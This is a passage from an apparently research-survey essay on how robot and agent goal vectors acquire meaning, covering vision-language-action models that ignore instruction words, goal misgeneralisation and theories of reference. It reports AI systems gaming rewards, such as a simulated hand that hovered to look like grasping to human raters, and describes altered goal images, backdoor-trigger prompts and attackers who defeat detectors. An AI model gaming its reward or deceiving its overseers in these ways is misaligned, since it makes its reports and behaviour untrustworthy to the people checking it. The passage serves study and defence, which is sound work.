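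Rewarding an agent for a wrong state is harmful because it gives the agent a reason to return to that state. An agent that misses a deserved reward can still find another.

Similarity rewards are often good enough to learn from, as the phone experiment also showed. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learned most of the tasks tried with CLIP's similarity between an image and a short description as their only reward. Larger CLIP models gave much better rewards. But average success is weak evidence about the worst state that scores well, and a longer or stronger search might reach that state.

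An agent may also produce something meaningless that scores well. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a text generator with CLIP similarity as a reward and warned that the generator might find incoherent sentences with high scores, but didn't measure how often this happens. To counter the problem, the paper added a second reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. A robot could similarly reject states unlike any in the recordings, but it would then also reject good outcomes that are new.

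### Defences

LeWorldModel can flag unusual inputs using surprise, the gap between the vector it predicted for the next image and the vector of the actual image. Bhosikar and colleagues tested this on altered camera images. Surprise caught every case where they altered a single frame. When they altered all the frames consistently, it caught only 42% to 59% of cases at a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. It can't catch an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal. Checking the weights doesn't help either, since they are unchanged, and the training penalty that spreads the vectors evenly doesn't protect against a small change to one image.

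They list other possible defences without testing them: smoothing the image or rounding its pixel values, comparing the goal's vector with that of the first camera image, and adversarial training of the encoder. The metamer results give some reason to expect adversarial training to help, but not to solve the problem. It is unknown whether an encoder trained so that its distances follow physical distances, as in SCALE, would be easier or harder to fool.

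Each of these needs testing against an attacker who knows about it, because such attackers have routinely broken the detectors proposed for image classifiers. This includes the comparison between a probe and the picture. A probe can read a quantity that has little influence on the distance, so an attacker might find a change that moves the goal but leaves the probe's reading correct.

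## Checking what a language goal refers to

A robot given a goal as a sentence acts on vectors computed from that sentence, and these vectors may represent something other than what the words mean. A goal sentence may therefore be no easier to inspect than a goal image, even though anyone can read it.

### From a sentence to a vector

A simple design uses a text encoder pretrained on a large amount of writing and keeps its weights frozen. The encoder turns "put the fork in the drawer" into one vector at the start of the task, and the policy learns from demonstrations which movements go with which vector. The vector stays the same throughout the task, so a person can log it and check it by encoding the sentence again.

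Vision-language-action models have no single goal vector. They split the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the camera image into patches, give each a vector, and pass all the vectors through the layers of a transformer. Each layer updates the vectors, called hidden states, by mixing in information from the others. The action module, which generates movements, uses these hidden states. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two ways of connecting it to them. In π0.5, the action module shares its layers with the language model. GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, has a separate action module that takes in information from the instruction only in every fourth layer. In models like these, the instruction's hidden states can change with each new camera image, although the words stay the same.

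In both designs, the policy learns from demonstrations how to act on the words. If the forks were always left of the sink in those demonstrations, a policy that treats "fork" as "the thing left of the sink" makes no mistakes in training.

### The text latent in π0

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) looked for the vector that encodes the task in π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The experiments use three suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. In the object suite, the robot puts a named object in a basket, and each task has its own layout. In the goal suite, it does different tasks in one scene. In the spatial suite, it picks out a bowl by its location, such as the one next to the plate.

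Li computes a "text latent" for each task as follows:

1. Run π0 on 20 recorded demonstrations of the task, with the normal instruction.
2. At every timestep, record the hidden states of the instruction's tokens in every layer except the last.
3. Average these over all timesteps and demonstrations, separately for each token position and layer.

The resulting text latent has one vector per token per layer. To test it, Li replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added the latent to the hidden states at every step. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per suite.

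| What π0 received | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Blank instruction | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Blank instruction plus text latent | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Prompt recovered from layer 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Prompt recovered from layer 2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Prompt recovered from layer 3 | 0.56 | not reported | 0.68 |

The text latent therefore contains enough information to bring back the behaviour. It may contain more than the meaning of the words, since the hidden states also contain information from the demonstration images.

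For the last three rows, Li turned one layer of the text latent back into words by replacing each vector with the vocabulary token whose vector points in the most similar direction. Unlike most ways of turning vectors into words, this produces a prompt that a tester can give back to the robot. The prompts recovered from layers 2 and 3 worked about 70% of the time on the object and spatial suites, and the best recovered prompt worked 66% of the time on the goal suite.

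Most of these prompts are unreadable even to someone who knows the original. They are mostly stray symbols and fragments of code, with an occasional word such as "black" or "stove". Li notes that such prompts could be used for private instructions or for backdoor attacks, in which a harmless-looking input triggers a chosen behaviour. A person reading a log of prompts would not recognise the task, and a filter that blocks certain words could miss it.

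### Names that stood for places

In the object suite, the target is in the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li ran the whole suite with only two instructions, "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target. Success rates stayed high in all four models tested, at 94% for π0, 86% for π0-fast, 99% for OpenVLA-OFT and 90% for UniVLA, even though the cream cheese and the soup were often elsewhere in the scene.

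Li then moved the targets to other positions, and all four models scored zero. The arm went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. Li calls this spatial overfitting and concludes that "cream cheese" in effect means whatever object is where the cream cheese stood during training.

A recovered prompt can succeed on the object suite just by sending the arm to the correct one of two places, so a high score there doesn't show that the vectors identify an object.

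Destinations had the same problem. In one test, a basket occupied the stove's old position, and the vectors for placing something on the stove made π0 put objects in the basket. In another, orange juice stood in the wine bottle's old position, and the bottle was elsewhere within reach. Given the vectors for the wine bottle, π0 picked up the juice.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) supports this with a different method. Copying activations from one task into a model carrying out another tended to make the robot move to where the first task's objects would have been.

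### Blending two instructions

π0 has learned to drop the cream cheese into the bowl and, as a separate task, to lift the bowl onto the cabinet. But it usually fails when the instruction is to put the cheese on the cabinet. Li built 20 tasks of this kind, in which the robot has learned to reach both the pick-up place and the drop-off place but has never made the trip between them. π0 succeeded in 9% of runs. UniVLA managed 21%, π0-fast 15% and OpenVLA-OFT 1%.

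Li raised π0's score to 83% by blending the text latents T₁ and T₂ of two familiar tasks. At step *i*, the method adds this to the instruction's hidden states:

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂), where α = *i*/λ

Here λ is usually the average length of a task. At the start, the method adds T₁ and subtracts T₂, which pushes the robot toward the beginning of the first task. Halfway through, it adds nothing. At the end, it subtracts T₁ and adds T₂, so the robot finishes the second task.

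This edit has a predictable result, which is rare for edits to hidden states. It runs part of one known behaviour and then part of another, and the person has to know when to switch. It doesn't produce a vector that means "cream cheese on top of the cabinet". For a wine bottle that starts near the bowl, Li had to shorten λ to 14 steps. Replacing the first written instruction with the second halfway through got 69%, so much of the gain comes from the order of the two behaviours.

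The blend also needs the new instruction to stay in place, since success fell to 25% when Li blanked the instruction. Sometimes the edit fails outright. When told to put the bowl next to the plate on the stove, the blended model put the bowl on the plate in every run.

Blended vectors also contain the errors of the original vectors. In the tests with the juice and the basket, π0 scored 85% with blended hidden states and blended token vectors from the written instructions, because the new objects stood in the old places. Someone who judged the edits by that score would wrongly think the vectors referred to objects rather than places.

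### When the image already reveals the task

A robot can do the right thing without using the instruction if the scene reveals the task. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected the vectors that a policy's image encoder produced during the ten tasks of the object suite, with no language input to the encoder, and trained a linear probe to predict the task from them. The probe was right 95.8% of the time.

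A second test used two recorded runs that began from the same scene with different instructions. A probe could distinguish the runs only after the robot had grasped something, because by then the robot's actions had changed the scene.

Even if a probe can predict the task from an instruction's hidden states, that information may not come from the words. If each task has its own scene, the probe may be detecting the scene, which the hidden states also encode. If the recording continues after the grasp, the probe may be detecting the robot's earlier choices. A fair test therefore uses several instructions in one scene and takes its measurements before the robot touches anything. It also trains the same probe on image features alone and reports how much better the probe does with the instruction's hidden states.

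Task success is also weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions, because it can succeed without them. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with one generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 that used the paper's steering method still scored 96.2% on the object suite, but only 5.4% on the goal suite, where every task has the same scene, so the scene doesn't reveal which one to do.

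The choice of uninformative instruction also matters. π0 scored only 28% on the object suite with Li's blank prompt, perhaps because a row of spaces is a strange input that disrupts the model rather than because it needed the missing words. A tester should try several uninformative instructions before concluding that the words matter.

### Changing the name while the scene stays fixed

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed only the name of the object to pick up. The new name referred to another object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object.

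| Setting and model | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

This agrees with what Fang and colleagues found for new instructions in familiar scenes, and the real-robot trials show that it doesn't happen only in simulation.

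Linear probes nevertheless recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from the instruction's hidden states in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Since the instruction contains the name, this shows that the model retains the word, but not that it connects the word to anything in the scene.

Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5 before and after training on the robot tasks. They found that its hidden states grouped by the object named before training, but that those in the middle layers grouped mostly by scene afterwards. They don't claim that this change causes the failures.

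The words of an instruction have some effect on what the robot does. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the goal suite. But a large drop under an unrelated instruction is no evidence that the robot would follow a sensible new one.

Chen and colleagues changed the instruction partway through tasks in the goal suite. OpenVLA-OFT, MolmoAct and π0.5 all succeed at over 90% of the suite's tasks when the instruction stays the same, but after a switch they completed the new task only 25%, 30% and 40% of the time, respectively.

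They also propose a cheaper check that doesn't require running the robot to the end of the task. At a given state *s*, it samples the policy's actions under many instructions and computes

I(A; L | *s*) = H(A | *s*) − H(A | *s*, L)

H measures how spread out the actions are, so the difference is the amount of spread that the instruction L explains. If the difference is near zero, the instruction has little effect on the actions at that state. Across models, the measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch. A high value is weaker evidence than a low one, because different instructions may lead to different wrong actions.

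### A test protocol

It takes two tests to tell whether a name refers to an object or a place. Suppose that in every demonstration the household robot found the forks to the left of the sink and the spoons to the right. The table shows where it would go under three explanations of its behaviour.

| Layout and instruction | "Fork" means forks | "Fork" means the left side | The robot ignores the words |
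|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, "fork" | Left, takes a fork | Left, takes a fork | Left, takes a fork |
| Usual layout, "spoon" | Right, takes a spoon | Right, takes a spoon | Left, takes a fork |
| Swapped layout, "fork" | Right, takes a fork | Left, takes a spoon | Left, takes a spoon |
| Swapped layout, "spoon" | Left, takes a spoon | Right, takes a fork | Left, takes a spoon |

Swapping the names in the usual layout catches a robot that ignores the words, but a robot that has learned which place goes with each name still passes. Moving the objects without changing the name can't tell these two robots apart, since both go left. Li's test with two instructions can't either, because each instruction came only with targets at its own place. The goal suite does separate them for π0, because the robot has to use the words to choose among tasks in one scene.

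The tester can move the named object, put something else in its old place, and record which object the robot's hand approaches first. The success rate alone is ambiguous, because a robot may recognise the object but lack the skill to grasp it in its new position. The tester can check for that skill by asking for an object that normally stands there.

One test is to change which object the instruction names, in a scene with several objects the robot can handle. If the robot's hand goes to the newly named object both in the usual layout and after the objects move, that is good evidence that the name refers to the object, at least for the objects and places tested.

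A tester can check that paraphrases and near-synonyms, such as "put the fork in the drawer" and "place the fork inside the drawer", lead to the same behaviour. Passing this test means little on its own, because a robot that ignores words will always pass. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models were largely insensitive to changes in wording, and further tests showed that they tended to ignore the instructions. The tester should therefore also change one word in a way that changes the task, such as "left" to "right", and check that the behaviour changes too.

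Wulff and Cangelosi changed instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in both ways. For each changed instruction, they restored one layer's original activations and measured how much closer the predicted movement came to the recorded one. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene had about as much effect as replacing it with a synonym, which suggests that the model makes little use of the name. They used recorded data and didn't run the robot, so the tests can't show whether it would have gone the right way. The π0.5 results are less reliable because the fast approximation behind most of them barely correlated with the exact measurement (0.09, against 0.95 for GR00T N1.7).

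*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single score for language robustness also depends substantially on how the testers reworded the instructions, so a report should include the wordings.

**One test is to name an absent object.** A robot told to pick up a red mug when there is none should stop or ask for clarification. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, treats declining as a valid and expected response. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) put one object on the table, asked for others, and described the result as "almost unconditional grasping". In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models kept making the same grasping movements after an irrelevant item had replaced the target.

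If a robot is asked for a mug when there isn't one and takes whatever is there, the name isn't limiting what it does. But many policies were trained only on instructions that were possible to carry out, so a robot that knows what a mug is might still grab a bowl because it has never learned to stop. This test is therefore better at showing that a policy is unsafe to instruct than at showing what its words refer to.

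Training can improve the results. *CAST* (2025) added labels describing other things the robot could have done in the same situation. This doubled the success rate in scenes with extra objects, where the image alone no longer reveals the task. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on examples in which the instruction changes midway, which raised success after a switch from 33% to 73% on a real robot. Fang and colleagues changed how the model chooses actions by amplifying the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction. A model improved in any of these ways still needs the test with moved objects, because better responses to new instructions could come from better knowledge of places.

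### One space for images and sentences

Some designers want a robot to accept either a photograph or a sentence as its goal. They use paired encoders like CLIP so that a sentence and the pictures it describes get similar vectors. Baumli and colleagues used CLIP for their phone agents.

A sentence is usually true of many pictures, so its vector has to be a compromise. Suppose a drawer has two compartments, and the image encoder outputs a fork's sideways position and its height. Forks in the compartments have the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If a sentence is true of both, and training minimises the average squared distance between its vector and these two, the sentence gets (0, 0). A fork balanced on the divider, at (0, 0.5), is then closer to the sentence's vector than a fork in either compartment, so any distance threshold that accepts the correct states also accepts this one.

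To check what a language goal refers to, a tester renders many scenes that make the sentence true and many near misses, encodes them all, and sees whether every true scene scores better than every near miss. The tester can also give the robot the sentence as its goal, then reset the scene and give it a matching photograph instead. If the robot behaves differently, the two goals aren't interchangeable, however close their vectors are.

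Vision-language-action models also put words and image patches into one space, but they can fail to match a word to the object it names. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the model's attention (the weights that set how much a word draws on each patch) stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. Li found that π0's hidden states drew mostly on the destination and the robot's arm, and less on the object to grasp.

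One suspected cause is that training on movements gradually distorts the links between words and images that the model learned earlier, as *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models* argues. UniVLA, the best of the unmodified models on Li's recombined tasks, trains its vision-language part separately from its action part. This is weak support for the explanation, because the models differ in other ways and UniVLA still scored zero when the objects moved.

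## What fixes a goal vector's meaning outside the training data

A robot that treats "fork" as a name for the left side of the sink makes no mistakes as long as the forks are kept there. Moving the forks reveals one difference between the two readings of the word, but there are always others, and no set of tests covers them all. So it matters whether anything determines what a goal vector means in situations nobody has tried.

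### Many goals fit the same training data

Suppose a person has labelled every state in the training data as meeting the goal or not, and some set of states, S, agrees with every label. Adding a state from outside the data to S, or removing it if it is already there, produces another set that agrees with every label. Ten states outside the data give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets that fit the labels equally well, and a robot's world contains far more than ten. By this underdetermination argument, the data rule out many meanings for a goal vector but leave many possible, so something other than the data must determine which one it has.

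In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level.

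In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred in cases outside the training data.

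Despite this argument, a trained agent's goal need not be vague. Once the weights are fixed, the encoder, scoring rule and tolerance determine whether any state that can be rendered and encoded counts as reaching the goal. With the toy encoder that gives a block at 60 the vector (0.05, 0.1), that block counts as reaching the goal (0, 0). The open question is whether to describe the goal vector as meaning "block near its place, or at 60", or as meaning "block near its place", with the encoder wrong about 60.

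Both descriptions predict the same behaviour from this encoder, but they lead to different decisions when an engineer retrains it and must choose whether to keep the block at 60 in the set. Under the first description, the encoder can't make mistakes, because the goal is defined as whatever it accepts. A person who set a goal can usually say what they wanted, but nobody can do that for a vector that the agent sampled for itself or that an optimiser tuned to raise scores.

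### The same problem with words

Philosophers first met this problem in language. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage in its life. Quine held that even all the speaker's behaviour together would not fix one correct translation.

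This version matters little for goal vectors, because a robot told to fetch a rabbit would do the same thing as one told to fetch an undetached rabbit part. Cases like the coin cause trouble because two readings fit the training data equally well but lead the agent to different places outside it.

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) showed that one can change what words refer to, all together, without changing the truth value of any sentence. For example, he reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" to be about cherries and trees. Embeddings can be reinterpreted in the same way. Three equally spaced vectors in a row could represent a block at positions 0, 1 and 2, or equally well a lamp at three levels of brightness. The distances between vectors therefore aren't enough to determine what the vectors represent.

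Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this point to language models. Researchers had found that a large model could arrange colour words in roughly the layout of real colours after seeing a few examples, and that models encode some information about where cities are. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as evidence that text carries information about the world, but they deny that this similarity in structure fixes reference, because a structure-preserving match between two sets is trivially easy to find.

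A goal vector encoded from a photograph is also linked to the world through the camera. Programs that only manipulate symbols lack any such link, which Harnad (1990) called the "symbol grounding problem". His example is learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains characters only with more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors have the same problem and that sensory input is not enough to solve it, because linking a vector to an image's vector only links two representations.

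In one thought experiment, brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next stretch of each recording. Even with data this rich, the network would have learned only to continue recordings. Robot models that predict the vector of the next camera image do a similar task on a smaller scale.

### What could settle the meaning

The simplest proposal is that a goal vector means whatever caused it, just as smoke carries information about fire because fire produces it. This fits an ordinary goal photograph, whose vector would mean the scene in front of the camera. But in a photograph of forks, the forks, the light reflecting off them and the pattern on the camera's sensor all help cause the vector, so the proposal still needs a way to pick which of them is its meaning.

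Defining a vector's meaning by its causes also leaves no room for error. If an encoder gives dimly lit spoons the vector it usually gives forks, both cause that vector, so the vector would have to mean "fork or dimly lit spoon". Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a main reason why causes aren't enough, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Sampled goal vectors are a different problem, since no scene caused them. And in the altered goal images of Bhosikar and colleagues, a picture of the block in one place caused the vector, but the planner mostly pushed the block toward a different place.

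Teleosemantic theories consider a state's history as well as its causes, and hold that the state means whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. Neurons in an early visual area of the brain fire at edges, and natural selection kept them because they do. If one of them fires with no edge present, it misrepresents. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something and that selection favoured it for carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions, most clearly when human raters reward true answers, because the truth of an answer depends on how the world is. They do not claim that such models understand anything.

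On this view, a goal vector's meaning depends heavily on the training objective. The agent of Nair and colleagues was rewarded for closeness to the goal in the embedding, so its training did not distinguish a puck in the right place from an image with a similar encoding. At most, its goal vectors were selected to track how images look. A policy rewarded according to a cube's actual position in a simulator is a better candidate for having goal vectors about cubes.

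In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about robots. They think attaching a language model to a robot body adds nothing if a separate subsystem controls the movement. They are more interested in vision-language-action models, since training keeps some internal states because those states help choose actions that bring about a particular outcome in the world.

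The main problem with this answer is that selection history is also compatible with more than one meaning. A frog snaps at both flies and pellets. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, selection favours a fly detector and a small-dark-moving-thing detector equally. The same problem arises for π0. If the cream cheese was always in one spot during training, tracking the spot would have worked as well as tracking the cheese, and Li's tests suggest that the model learned the spot.

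In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) also objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that fed or starved, whereas a language model was selected for producing adequate language and is connected to the world indirectly, through the people who rated it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answered a related worry by pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it through a chain of other speakers. Cojocariu's objection has little force against a robot whose reward depends on where a physical cube ends up, but more against an agent rewarded by CLIP, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote.

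A vector's meaning could also be fixed by use, so that it means the states the agent brings about when given that vector as its goal. This account covers vectors without a source, and it gives a sensible result for the robot that goes left whenever it hears "fork". But it has trouble with clumsy agents. If a robot drops every cup it tries to shelve, the account seems to imply that its goal is broken cups.

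Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe cases in which ability is confused with aim. A stone in a maze with some cheese can't move, so it would behave the same way if it wanted the cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every move a mouse makes ends in the black hole, so aimless wandering looks like perfect pursuit of it. Everitt and colleagues propose a method that might help with such cases. It measures an agent's abilities separately, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

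### Leaving it to the observer

The last candidate is the interpreter. On this view, an agent's goal is whichever one makes the best sense of its behaviour, and there is no deeper fact. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a measure that MacDermott and colleagues based on this idea. It scores a decision as more directed at a goal the better we can predict the decision by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. The score is lowest when actions are random and highest when each action is uniquely best for the goal.

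Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective, and that each one measures only how well somebody's formal model fits the system. Their most useful argument for anyone with a goal vector is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. We don't know whether it would chase a replacement, or which ingredient it would go for if someone separated the cheese. One observer can describe the goal with *n* conditions and another can add one more, and everything the mouse has done so far fits both descriptions.

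Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that there are strict limits on what we can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its internal model of the world is inaccurate or when its situation is unfamiliar.

The granularity argument is correct about descriptions, but it doesn't make everything depend on the observer. An observer decides whether to ask about the difference between clean and dirty forks, but whether the encoder gives them different vectors and whether the robot treats them differently are matters of fact. However, nobody can ask about every difference.

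Interpreters are also biased toward readings that make sense to people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the contents of these systems may be partly or wholly "alien", because the systems have such different training histories and standards of success. For example, if a vector tracks a mixture of shine and outline, an interpreter will read it as "fork", and that reading will hold until the robot meets a matt plastic fork.

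A commenter on their post argues that meaning comes from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs, and that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. On that view, a goal vector would have only the meaning people give it. Even if that is true, an engineer still needs to predict which forks the robot will put away.

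### When the encoder changes

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is a function of the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old states don't exist in the new model, so the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc proposes translating the goal using the map between old and new states that best preserves how the states respond to actions and what the agent observes in them.

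The same problem arises on a small scale whenever an encoder keeps learning. Suppose retraining changes the block-and-lamp encoder from (0.1*q*, *n*) to (0.2*q*, *n*, *c*), where *c* is 1 for a red block and −1 for a blue one. The old goal (0.5, 0) meant a block of either colour at 5 with the lamp off. If there is no source photograph to encode again, someone has to translate the vector into the new encoding.

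The obvious way to convert old vectors to new ones is to encode many recorded states with both encoders and fit a map from the old vectors to the new. The fitted map will double the first number. The old vector has no information about colour, so the best fit for *c* is its average over the recordings.

| Share of red blocks in the recordings | Translated goal | Red block at 5 | Blue block at 5 |
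|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0, 0) | distance 1, fails | distance 1, fails |
| 95% | (1, 0, 0.9) | distance 0.1, passes | distance 1.9, fails |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the first translation gives a goal that nothing satisfies. The second turns "a block at 5" into "a red block at 5", and the colour requirement comes entirely from the mix of recordings. A person could fix this by making the scoring rule ignore the third number, but only if they knew that this number represents colour and that the old goal did not depend on colour. This would be harder in a network with hundreds of unlabelled numbers, which may have changed in many such ways at once.

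De Blanc's method works on models with a short list of states. Even for these models, the map can preserve only what the old model contained, so it can't determine how a goal applies to distinctions the old model lacked.

### What people care about and what they can see

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people care about variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, friends' happiness or a clean kitchen, which they neither observe directly nor define in terms of atoms. To give an AI system a human goal, one has to find which variables in its model, or in the world, correspond to the ones in the person's head. There may be none, since a person's model can be wrong, and then it isn't clear what it would mean for them to get what they care about.

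The owner of the household robot cares whether the forks are clean, meaning roughly free of old food and germs, but the camera records only light. An encoder may have a direction that tracks something correlated with cleanliness, such as shine. In ordinary kitchens that direction gives the right answer nearly every time, but it still picks out shine, so it would also count a shiny fork wiped with a greasy cloth as clean.

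Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask how to learn what a network's internal state implies about such hidden facts. In their example, a vault holds a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second network, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

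Two different reporters do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's internal state into facts about the vault. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and outputs that. Their answers match whenever the person is right. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the first reporter outputs "no" and the second outputs "yes".

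Every probe or decoder for a goal vector is a reporter in this sense. If people label the training images by eye, a probe that predicts what people would say fits the labels at least as well as one that predicts the true state, and better wherever people make mistakes. Labels from a simulator's true state, or from weighing and opening objects, remove this advantage in the cases they cover.

The goal itself can have the same fault. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge short videos of its attempts. In some runs the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The people's approval had picked out states that looked like a grasp from the camera's position, whether or not the hand held the ball.

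Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many remedies, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow to compute, and for each they describe a conceivable case in which training still selects the wrong reporter. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and their counterexamples show that none of these remedies is guaranteed to work. They don't estimate how often a real probe would go wrong.

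### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners tend to divide up the world in the same way, which would make these problems smaller. Most details of a fork, such as the motion of its molecules, make no difference to anything far away, and those that do can be reduced to a short summary that includes its shape, position and weight. A wide range of learners should arrive at roughly the same summaries, because these help predict everything else. If the hypothesis is right, a network's concept of a fork and a person's will agree on most new cases, and no learner would come up with the awkward alternatives in the underdetermination argument.

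The best evidence for this comes from comparing networks. In work that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) learned accurate linear maps between the embeddings of 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images. The maps fit better as the models grew. Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that a linear projection from a vision model into a language model was often enough for the language model to write correct captions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collected more such results and argued that networks are converging on a shared model of reality.

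Agreement between models is still far from complete. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models and found a highest alignment score of about 0.16 out of a possible 1, leaving open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. Model metamers are evidence against agreement, since the late-layer false matches that Feather and colleagues found for one network were mostly unrecognizable to other networks and to people. Several key claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis also had no proof when Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed its theorems.

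In these studies, a linear map fitted between two embeddings on ordinary objects shows that the networks arrange those objects in similar ways. A goal vector's meaning also depends on where the boundary of its satisfaction set falls. That boundary might run between a fork and a bent fork, or between a block 9 pixels off and one 15 pixels off, and two networks with the same broad arrangement could put it in different places. The two networks could also put it in the same place, but not where people would, if both learned from the same photographs of shiny forks.

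Many of the encoders that supply goal vectors are small. When researchers trained LeWorldModel on two-ball scenes in 2026, its embedding distance tracked one ball but not the one the agent controlled, even though a ball's position is about as natural an abstraction as there could be. The optimistic view is more plausible for large pretrained encoders and common objects, where underdetermination also matters least.

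### Predicting the choice from the training history

If the training data don't fix a goal vector's meaning in new situations, in practice the network's tendencies do, including which features it learns first and which it confuses. Those tendencies may be regular enough to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they are, using agents in small mazes.

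Each agent saw an image of an 8-by-8 maze and learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others trained on a second object for another 3 million after that. Some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward. This produced 298 agents.

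Brown and Young then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the agents' choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct in 89.7% of cases. Training did not require this consistency, since no agent had to choose between two rewarded objects.

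Overall, shape affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while an agent trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. The weight given to "red" therefore depended on the shape it was paired with.

Goals from early in training also affected an agent's later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, further training strengthened the preference for that feature and limited learning of the new one, so an agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses came to prefer red more strongly and crosses only weakly.

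To predict such preferences, Brown and Young describe each agent by ten hidden numbers, *w*, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object is

value = φ · S*w*

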